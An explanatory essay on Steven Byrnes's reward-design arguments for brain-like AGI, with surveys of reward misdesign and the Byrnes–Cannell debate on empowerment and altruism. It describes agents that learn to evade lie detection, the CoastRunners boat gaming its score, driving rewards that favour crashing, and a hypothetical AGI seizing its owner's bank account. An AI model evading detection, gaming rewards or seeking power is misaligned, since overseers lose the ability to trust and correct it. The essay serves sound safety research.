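Most of these plans rely on measuring something in the world, whether a smile, a heart rate or a user's rating. Byrnes uses lying to explain why he thinks this is dangerous. A developer who wants an honest agent might subtract reward whenever it lies. But the program can subtract reward only when something detects the lie, so the agent's expected reward from lying is:

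gain from the lie − chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a successful lie gains 1, the penalty is 10, and telling the truth earns 0.

| Choice | Chance of detection | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | – | 0 |
| Tell a careless lie | 90% | −8 |
| Tell a careful lie | 1% | 0.9 |

Training makes careless lies rarer and careful ones more common. The developer could raise the penalty to 1,000, which would reduce the expected reward for the careful lie to −9. But if the agent finds a lie that nobody can detect, the expected penalty is zero no matter how large a penalty the developer sets.

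The agent's learned values change in the same direction. Suppose the detector catches 60 of 100 lies, and the penalty is again 10. If the agent's value function depends only on whether a statement is a lie, its best prediction is a penalty of 6, which is wrong for every lie. If it also depends on whether people can check the statement, it can predict a penalty of 10 for the 60 lies that are caught and none for the other 40. Learning reduces prediction errors, so it favours the second version, and the agent ends up avoiding detection more than it avoids lying.

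The argument depends on the detector missing some lies. If it caught every lie, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught would both make the agent honest. Byrnes also expects developers to notice flagrant lying and fix it through ordinary debugging, so the remaining problem is the lying they don't notice.

Alternatively, the agent might learn to dislike lying in general before it can tell which lies are safe. Developers could then stop updating its values so that later experience didn't teach it to make exceptions. Byrnes takes this idea seriously, but he thinks that switching off learning of this kind after a set time is too crude. The agent's values would no longer adjust to the reward function's errors. But they would depend on the order in which the agent had learned things, and developers would have to work out how those values applied to new ideas and technologies.

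The calculation shows that an imperfect detector rewards some lies. Byrnes also argues that the agent would learn more generally that breaking rules is good when nobody notices, and that it might eventually copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power. How broadly the agent would apply this lesson depends on how it generalises, which the calculation cannot determine.

### Rewards that respond to thoughts

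People also do wrong without being caught, and Byrnes wants to know why this doesn't make all of them ruthless. He imagines a powerful being that offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out.

Byrnes's explanation is that a person can receive a reward or penalty merely by thinking. He uses the fear of spiders to show how this might work. The brainstem can detect a large spider in view and send a negative reward, but it can't directly detect one that has crawled under the bed. If the penalty depended only on what was visible, a person could escape it by closing their eyes and would learn that hidden spiders are fine. Byrnes proposes that learned circuits he calls Thought Assessors detect how closely the thought of the hidden spider resembles the sight of one, and trigger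 a real penalty.

Similarly, the thought of a suffering friend can hurt even when the friend is far away. Looking elsewhere does not fully remove the penalty, because the person still believes the friend is suffering. This kind of reward would be harder to cheat than a smile detector, but the reward function would have to read something inside the agent's learned model.

### Marblestone's case for studying the brain first

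Adam Marblestone, who wrote the essay on Byrnes's theory in Asterisk, thinks neuroscience could help developers design such rewards. He divides machine learning into architectures, learning rules and training signals. He argues that researchers have made great progress on the first two but have explored only a small part of the possible training signals. In 2016, he proposed that evolution had given the brain many specialised training signals.

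Songbirds provide some of his best evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note comes closer to the memorised song than expected. No simple sensor for the outside world could supply this signal, because it depends on a memory that differs from bird to bird. The brain also suppresses these error signals when the bird sings to a potential mate, so the bird performs the song instead of correcting it.

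Fruit flies have about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre in the brain. Marblestone takes this as a sign that even a simple brain trains many separate predictors, as Byrnes's theory requires. Both examples make it more plausible that a brain can compute elaborate internal rewards, but neither involves kindness, so they don't show that human compassion works this way.

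Laughter is a better example of how a simple social reflex could become attached to abstract ideas. Byrnes thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling. Researchers have found related circuits in rats. As a child grows up, a learned predictor could start triggering the same reflex at a joke or an awkward silence.

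Marblestone suggests comparing the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. If one species cares for its neighbours' young and a close relative does not, the differences between their circuits might show what makes care rewarding. Hinton has suggested that AI should have a maternal instinct, since a baby can influence a far more capable mother, and Marblestone thinks such research could help develop that idea.

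He thinks testing Byrnes's theory would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. Even if researchers fully understood human drives, those drives might not work in a superintelligence. He also accepts that the theory will have little to offer AI safety if language models can reach general intelligence without a brain-like design.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes's current hypotheses centre on two social rewards. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that the friend is suffering. Approval reward depends on how the friend feels about you. He gives an example in another post, *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*. If you and a woman called Zoe are paying attention to each other and she seems pleased, you feel good, so you learn to want her to like you and what you are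 doing.

Approval reward can also work when Zoe is absent. Someone whose friends admire baggy jeans may feel a little pride when putting on a pair, because they imagine how the friends would react. Byrnes suspects that many people imagine such reactions thousands of times a day, often without noticing. He thinks this habit helps explain why people follow norms even in private.

Byrnes traces both rewards to a single proposed circuit that can also produce spite. If the brain classes someone as an enemy, that person's suffering becomes pleasant. A developer might want to fix this setting so that the agent treats everyone as a friend, but Byrnes warns that removing an emotion could interfere with the agent's ability to understand that emotion in others, if people recognise feelings partly by simulating them.

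Neither reward would be safe alone. A powerful agent with only sympathy reward might keep everyone drugged and blissful, whether or not they agreed. Approval reward could encourage the agent to respect people's wishes, but also to flatter or brainwash them. Byrnes hopes that pride in being honest would limit this, as he thinks it does in some people. He says he doesn't know whether such pride would survive in an agent far more powerful than everyone around it.

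### How far these ideas are from code

By July 2026, Byrnes was working on how to put these drives into an AGI and had an outline but no program. A developer would first have to find the parts of the agent's learned model that represent human emotions and label them so that the reward function could read them. Byrnes leans towards doing this with interpretability, the study of what a neural network's internal activity represents. Nobody has a detailed theory of human emotions, which would make the labelling easier.

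The agent would then have to apply these concepts to the right things. Existing software can detect faces and speech, which would be a start. The agent may be indifferent to some people if the detectors are too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they are too broad.

Finally, the developer would have to decide whether to keep updating the labels as the agent learns. If the updates continue, the agent could learn to exploit mistakes in them, as in the lying example, but if they stop, the labels might not fit ideas the agent acquires later. Byrnes finds both options unattractive and has no general solution.

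His preferred plan for now is an AGI that enjoys working out the truth and takes pride in sharing it, even when people don't want to hear it. It would advise people on how to protect the world from dangerous AI and leave the decisions to them. He expects the plan to fail but considers the alternatives worse.

Byrnes works at Astera, an organisation that is trying to build brain-like AGI. It employs a few researchers who focus on safety, though he reports that his colleagues on the project do not all share his view of the danger. Those colleagues could add a curiosity reward using a published formula, but to add a sympathy reward they would first have to turn his outline into an algorithm.

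## How well do these agents predict what developers of brain-like AGI would do?

Predicting a brain-like AGI's reward from existing agents assumes that the agents' developers chose the rewards themselves and that AGI developers would have similar reasons for their choices. Both assumptions are only partly true.

### How practitioners choose rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of these, 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, which means writing a reward, training an agent and adjusting the reward after seeing the result. The researchers then watched 30 people with experience in the field, mostly doctoral students, spend an hour designing a reward.

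The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose a reward for each of four states. The table compares the reward that matches the score with one participant's choice.

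| State | Reward that matches the score | One participant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | 1 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The participant had ranked the states from worst to best, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. If the agent is lucky, it reaches the food without getting thirsty, eats for nine steps, then gets thirsty and walks nine steps back. It earns about 9 × 0.3 + 9 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 2.7. If it spent those 27 steps drinking, it could earn up to 8.1. The best policy for this reward is therefore to stay at the water and never eat.

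Most participants (83%) ranked the states in this way, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. 53% submitted a reward that led to the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. Nearly all participants (97%) added rewards or penalties that weren't part of the score, although every available algorithm could learn from the score alone.

Trial and error also produced rewards that suited one algorithm and failed with others. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. Fifteen had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents learned from them. The ranking with a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking with 0.8. With one reward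 function, agents scored an average of about 94,000 at a discount factor of 0.8 and 13,000 at 0.99.

The details of a published reward are therefore a poor guide to what would suit a different learning algorithm. Agent57's curiosity weights, for example, might be useless in a brain-like AGI. The way developers choose a reward is more likely to carry over. They try a term and keep it if the results they measure improve. They may keep a curiosity reward because it raises a score, but they would keep a reward for concern about others only if they measured something that such concern improves.

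The study used a single toy task, and most participants were students with an hour to spend on it. AGI developers would have far more time. They would also face a harder problem, since there is no agreed way to score a general agent.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Driving is a better test than a grid of food and water, because a driver can hurt people. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train self-driving cars, and examined ten in detail. All eight research groups that explained how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

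At least 13 of the 19 papers used rewards for following rules of thumb, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues then compared the reward a car would earn by staying parked with the reward it would earn by driving halfway to its destination and crashing. For example, if a car earns 1 for each kilometre and loses 3 for a collision, crashing halfway through a 10 km trip earns 5 − 3 = 2, while staying parked earns 0. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for this comparison, and in seven of those nine, crashing earned more.

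The other two passed this test but still tolerated a great deal of risk. To measure how much, the researchers calculated the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

parked = p × success + (1 − p) × crash

If we raise the collision penalty in the example to 15, a crash earns −10 and a successful trip earns 10. The two options are equal at p = 0.5, so the reward favours driving even if the car crashes on almost half its trips, or about once every 15 km. None of the nine rewards required a crash rate lower than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest favoured driving even at about 2,000 times that rate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

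Weak penalties can help an agent learn, since an agent that crashes constantly at first may learn never to move if crashes are penalized heavily. Similarly, Gran Turismo Sophy's developers found that very large penalties led their agent to pull over. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper weight as the agent improves.

These findings support Byrnes's complaint that researchers give the reward too little thought, even when other people's safety is at stake. But the rewards came from research papers, and the researchers didn't lose customers or face lawsuits for tolerating crashes. A company that put such a car on the road would soon have to change the reward.

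### A score that somebody else wrote

Developers can also get a bad reward by using an existing score instead of designing a reward themselves. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed a high score would mean a good race, so they used the score as the reward.

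The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never needed to finish the race. Its average score was 20% higher than human players'. DeepMind (2020) uses the same example to show how rewards along the way can change which behaviour is best.

Clark and Amodei suggest that copying human players or using a little human feedback might have prevented the problem. Human feedback would add a social reward, but only to get the boat to finish the race.

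Most of the rewards used to train the best-known agents, such as Atari points, came with the benchmarks. The agents' developers chose the benchmarks, but they didn't decide whether an agent should care about anyone. The reward choices they made themselves, such as adding a novelty bonus to Agent57 or leaving one out of Dreamer, are the most informative about what developers of brain-like AGI would do.

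Benchmarks also affect which agents become well known, because researchers prefer tasks with a clear score and an agent becomes famous by getting a high one. A kindness reward could only distract an Atari agent from scoring points, and a paper about such an agent would be unlikely to attract much notice. The absence of social rewards, even across many leading agents, may therefore be weak evidence of what developers would do outside benchmarks.

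However, AGI developers could also borrow an existing score. A company might reward its AGI for profit or the number of completed tasks because it already tracks them, which would repeat the CoastRunners mistake with much higher stakes.

### How much does a missing social reward tell us?

A short calculation can show why the kind of task matters. The probabilities below are illustrative guesses, not measurements. Suppose we consider two possibilities equally likely:

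- Neglect: developers leave out rewards for other people's welfare even when their agent affects people.
- Care: developers usually include such rewards when their agent affects people.

Bayes' rule tells us how to update after looking at an agent:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if neglect) / P(observation if care)

In a solo game, almost any developer would leave out a welfare reward. Suppose the probability of leaving it out is 99% if developers neglect welfare and 98% if they care about it. Finding no such reward then changes the odds of neglect from 1 to 0.99/0.98 ≈ 1.01, which raises its probability from 50% to 50.3%.

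Suppose an agent works among people, and the probability of finding no welfare reward is 90% under neglect and 30% under care. If the reward is missing, the odds of neglect rise to 3 and the probability to 75%. If it's present, the odds fall to 0.1/0.7 ≈ 0.14 and the probability to 12.5%.

| Observation | Probability of neglect afterwards |
|---|---|
| No welfare reward in one solo game | 50.3% |
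| No welfare reward in ten independent solo games | 52.5% |
| No welfare reward in one task among people | 75% |
| Welfare reward in one task among people | 12.5% |

With these numbers, about 108 solo games would provide as much evidence as one task among people. Agent57's 57 games would count as fewer than 57 observations, because its developers used one reward design for all of them.

The probabilities are different for a reward for a teammate's success, because developers who cared only about winning might well include one, as OpenAI Five's developers did. If the chance of finding such a reward is 60% under neglect and 70% under care, finding one lowers the probability of neglect only from 50% to about 46%. Team rewards and penalties for collisions are therefore weak evidence about kindness.

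### What would be different for a general agent?

Users of a general agent could complain, people it harmed could sue its developers, and regulators could ban it. Knox and colleagues list the groups with a stake in how a self-driving car behaves, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, regulators and nearby residents. A general agent would affect at least as many groups. These pressures make developers less likely to use only a task score and curiosity as the reward.

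But the law mostly deals with harm that somebody can measure. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision and how far the cars travel between disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software. As Knox and colleagues note, each of these measures covers only distance and a count of one kind of bad event. A cautious safety driver who takes over often makes the disengagement figure worse and the collision figure better. Such rules give a company good reason to penalise crashes, but it doesn't need a car that cares about pedestrians. If it penalises only harm that regulators would detect, it also gives the software an incentive to avoid detection, which worries Byrnes.

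Developers could instead ask a language model to judge whether the agent is behaving considerately. In a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a reader points out that companies already do something like this when they use a language model to interpret a written constitution and produce the reward. The reader thinks this raises many of the same questions as a brain-like AGI's reward. Language model researchers have no field of reward design either, since they mostly study the few rewards already in use instead of trying alternatives.

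A judge like this would let developers add a social reward without finding out how the brain produces sympathy. They would also have a commercial reason to try it, since preference rewards have helped make chatbots popular. This is one of the better reasons to think the first brain-like AGI might have some social reward.

The comparison has a weakness, though. The same reader thinks reinforcement learning mostly selects among behaviours that a language model has already learned from human text. A brain-like AGI that started from scratch would have no such behaviours, so the judge would have to shape its conduct from the beginning, and the AGI might learn only to look considerate.

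In a separate discussion, another commenter argued that the morality people express in language is a better basis for AI than human social instincts, which let most people eat meat without much concern for animals. Developers who agreed might choose to leave out these instincts and try to turn written moral ideas into a value function. Byrnes would then be right that developers left them out, but the reason would not be that they had neglected the problem.

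### Would curiosity and empowerment be enough?

Jacob Cannell, a startup founder who writes about AI and neuroscience, agrees with Byrnes that most of the brain learns from scratch but disagrees about what drives the learning. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell (2022) argues that the main driver of human intelligence is empowerment, or control over the future. Curiosity serves empowerment because an agent that predicts the world better can also control it better. Cannell thinks the desire for status and fun has much the same origin. A child discovers that its parents' beliefs determine what it can do, so it learns to influence those beliefs as it learned to control its limbs.

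*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (Byrnes, 2022) sets out where Byrnes and Cannell disagree and includes Cannell's replies. Byrnes accepts that many human drives tend to increase empowerment, but he doesn't think a baby can work out which actions will do so. He thinks evolution instead supplied separate drives that roughly have this effect. For example, a fear of heights keeps people from falling off cliffs whether or not they have thought about their future options.

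Play-fighting was one of their test cases. Byrnes thinks young animals need an innate drive to play, because the practice may not benefit them for years. Cannell answered that an animal pinned to the floor has few options, so it learns to avoid being pinned. Byrnes replied that this explains why the animal tries to win, but not why it starts a fight when it could be resting. Byrnes also argued that people's genes affect how much they care about status, which suggests an innate drive. Cannell thought genes could have this effect indirectly, by changing how much weight a person's brain gives to curiosity and control.

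Neither case shows how many drives people have, but developers mainly need to know which drives an AGI requires. Cannell considers some mixture of curiosity and empowerment necessary and sufficient for a powerful AGI, although not for a safe one. He argues that simple task rewards barely work even in Atari and the real world rarely provides a score.

The Atari results give this argument only partial support. R2D2 with a bandit was rewarded only with points and beat the human benchmark on all but the three games where points are hardest to find. There is less evidence that curiosity and empowerment are sufficient. Cannell cites agents that learned to walk, open doors and escape predators by maximising approximations of empowerment, but he acknowledges that their worlds were simple and they often knew the rules in advance. In Craftax, many of the rewards for control worked no better than random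 exploration.

Byrnes adds a drive to pay attention to people so that a curious AGI won't spend forever studying useless patterns. Cannell thinks empowerment avoids this problem because it rewards influence over the world. He also doubts that children need a special drive to attend to speech, since babies hear so much of it that any good learner would pick it up.

Despite these differences, Byrnes and Cannell both expect an AGI to start with an intrinsic drive to explore. Developers would have even more reason to include one if Cannell is right than if Byrnes is. Cannell's view would change the forecast mainly by adding control to the list of likely rewards.

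### Would such an AGI have human values?

Cannell expects the first AGIs to have values mostly within the human range. He thinks that people's long-term goals, such as getting rich or saving the world, are concepts they learn from their culture. An AGI with a similar learning system and experience would absorb similar concepts, and it couldn't easily reinvent human history to arrive at completely alien ones.

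Byrnes agrees that a successful AGI may well learn the way the brain does, but thinks that each of a thousand different reward functions could give it a wildly different set of desires. An AGI could also understand human values without sharing them, just as he thinks some sociopaths understand honour without being motivated by it.

Byrnes and Cannell discussed a developer called Alice who wants an AGI to make her money. Byrnes suggested she might reward it for curiosity and for increases in her bank balance. Cannell thought this would obviously be disastrous, because once the AGI was more capable than Alice, it would do best by taking control of the account. Byrnes agreed that this was obvious to the two of them, but still saw a good chance that somebody would try it.

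They disagree partly about how well such a reward would work. Cannell thinks most attempts to build an AGI with an odd goal would either fail to make it powerful or produce one that simply seeks power. That wouldn't reassure Alice much, because people also seek power, so an AGI could have values within the human range and still be dangerous.

### Would developers add altruism?

Cannell's proposal makes a social reward look much easier to write. He argues that a selfish AGI and an altruistic one could have almost the same design. Both would use a world model to predict the future and estimate how much control somebody has in that future. The selfish AGI would maximise its own control, and the altruistic one would maximise other people's.

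Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, at Oxford and DeepMind, have tested a simple version. Their assistant didn't know what another agent, the leader, was trying to achieve. It earned reward for increasing the number of states the leader could reach. When the result of each action is certain, we can write this as:

r = log₂(number of states the leader can reach)

Suppose the leader is shut in a room with 9 squares and could reach 25 if a door were open. Opening the door raises the assistant's reward from about 3.2 to 4.6. In experiments, the assistant learned to open a door and to get out of the leader's way. When it could plan only a few steps ahead, it sometimes blocked the leader from entering a narrow tunnel that led to a large reward, because the leader would have few options inside the tunnel. In a game of tag, rewarding the assistant for the choices available to the leader worked better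 than training it directly to protect the leader.

This is a social reward with a published formula, so developers could try it without first understanding sympathy. But counting reachable squares is much easier than measuring a person's freedom. Byrnes asked himself how someone could use a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible, and had no idea. He expects an AGI's concept of empowerment to be similarly unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

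He also objects that people want options so that they can use them. Someone who spends their savings on a house has less money for anything else, but may be very happy with the house. An AGI that always wanted people to have more options later would prefer that they never spend the money, and might try to change what they want. For example, it could replace friendship with a more efficient system of contracts and remove people's desire for friends.

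Cannell proposes having the AGI maximise people's empowerment at a particular date, such as 2048, and leaving them free to use it from 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would avoid the specific problem of an AGI that never lets people use their empowerment. Cannell would also add a learned model of people's short-term wishes, so they could enjoy themselves in the meantime. Byrnes suspects that if that model were good enough, the empowerment reward would be unnecessary or even harmful.

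They agree more about what developers should do. Both want researchers to understand human altruism well enough to write it into an AGI's code, and to test AGIs in isolated simulations before using them. Both think a crude innate detector could help the reward function find the right learned concept, much as a simple face detector might help a baby's brain locate what it has learned about people. Cannell grants that altruism is probably more fragile than curiosity, and that some researchers don't seem interested in including it.

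Byrnes accepted in their discussion that people will want to give AGIs something like altruism, but he worries that they won't know how, and that some will leave it out just to see what happens. This makes his forecast more plausible, because it no longer requires every developer to be indifferent to altruism. Developers could want an AGI to be kind, find that curiosity and a task score already work, and postpone the harder work of making it kind.

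Developers might not discover the omission through trial and error. Cannell expects selfish and altruistic AGIs to behave alike at first, since both would need knowledge and resources, and he thinks people would find it very hard to distinguish them by their words or actions. He hopes that simulations and tools for inspecting the AGI's internal workings would reveal the difference. Without such tests, a developer who tried both rewards might see the same good results and keep whichever was easier to write.
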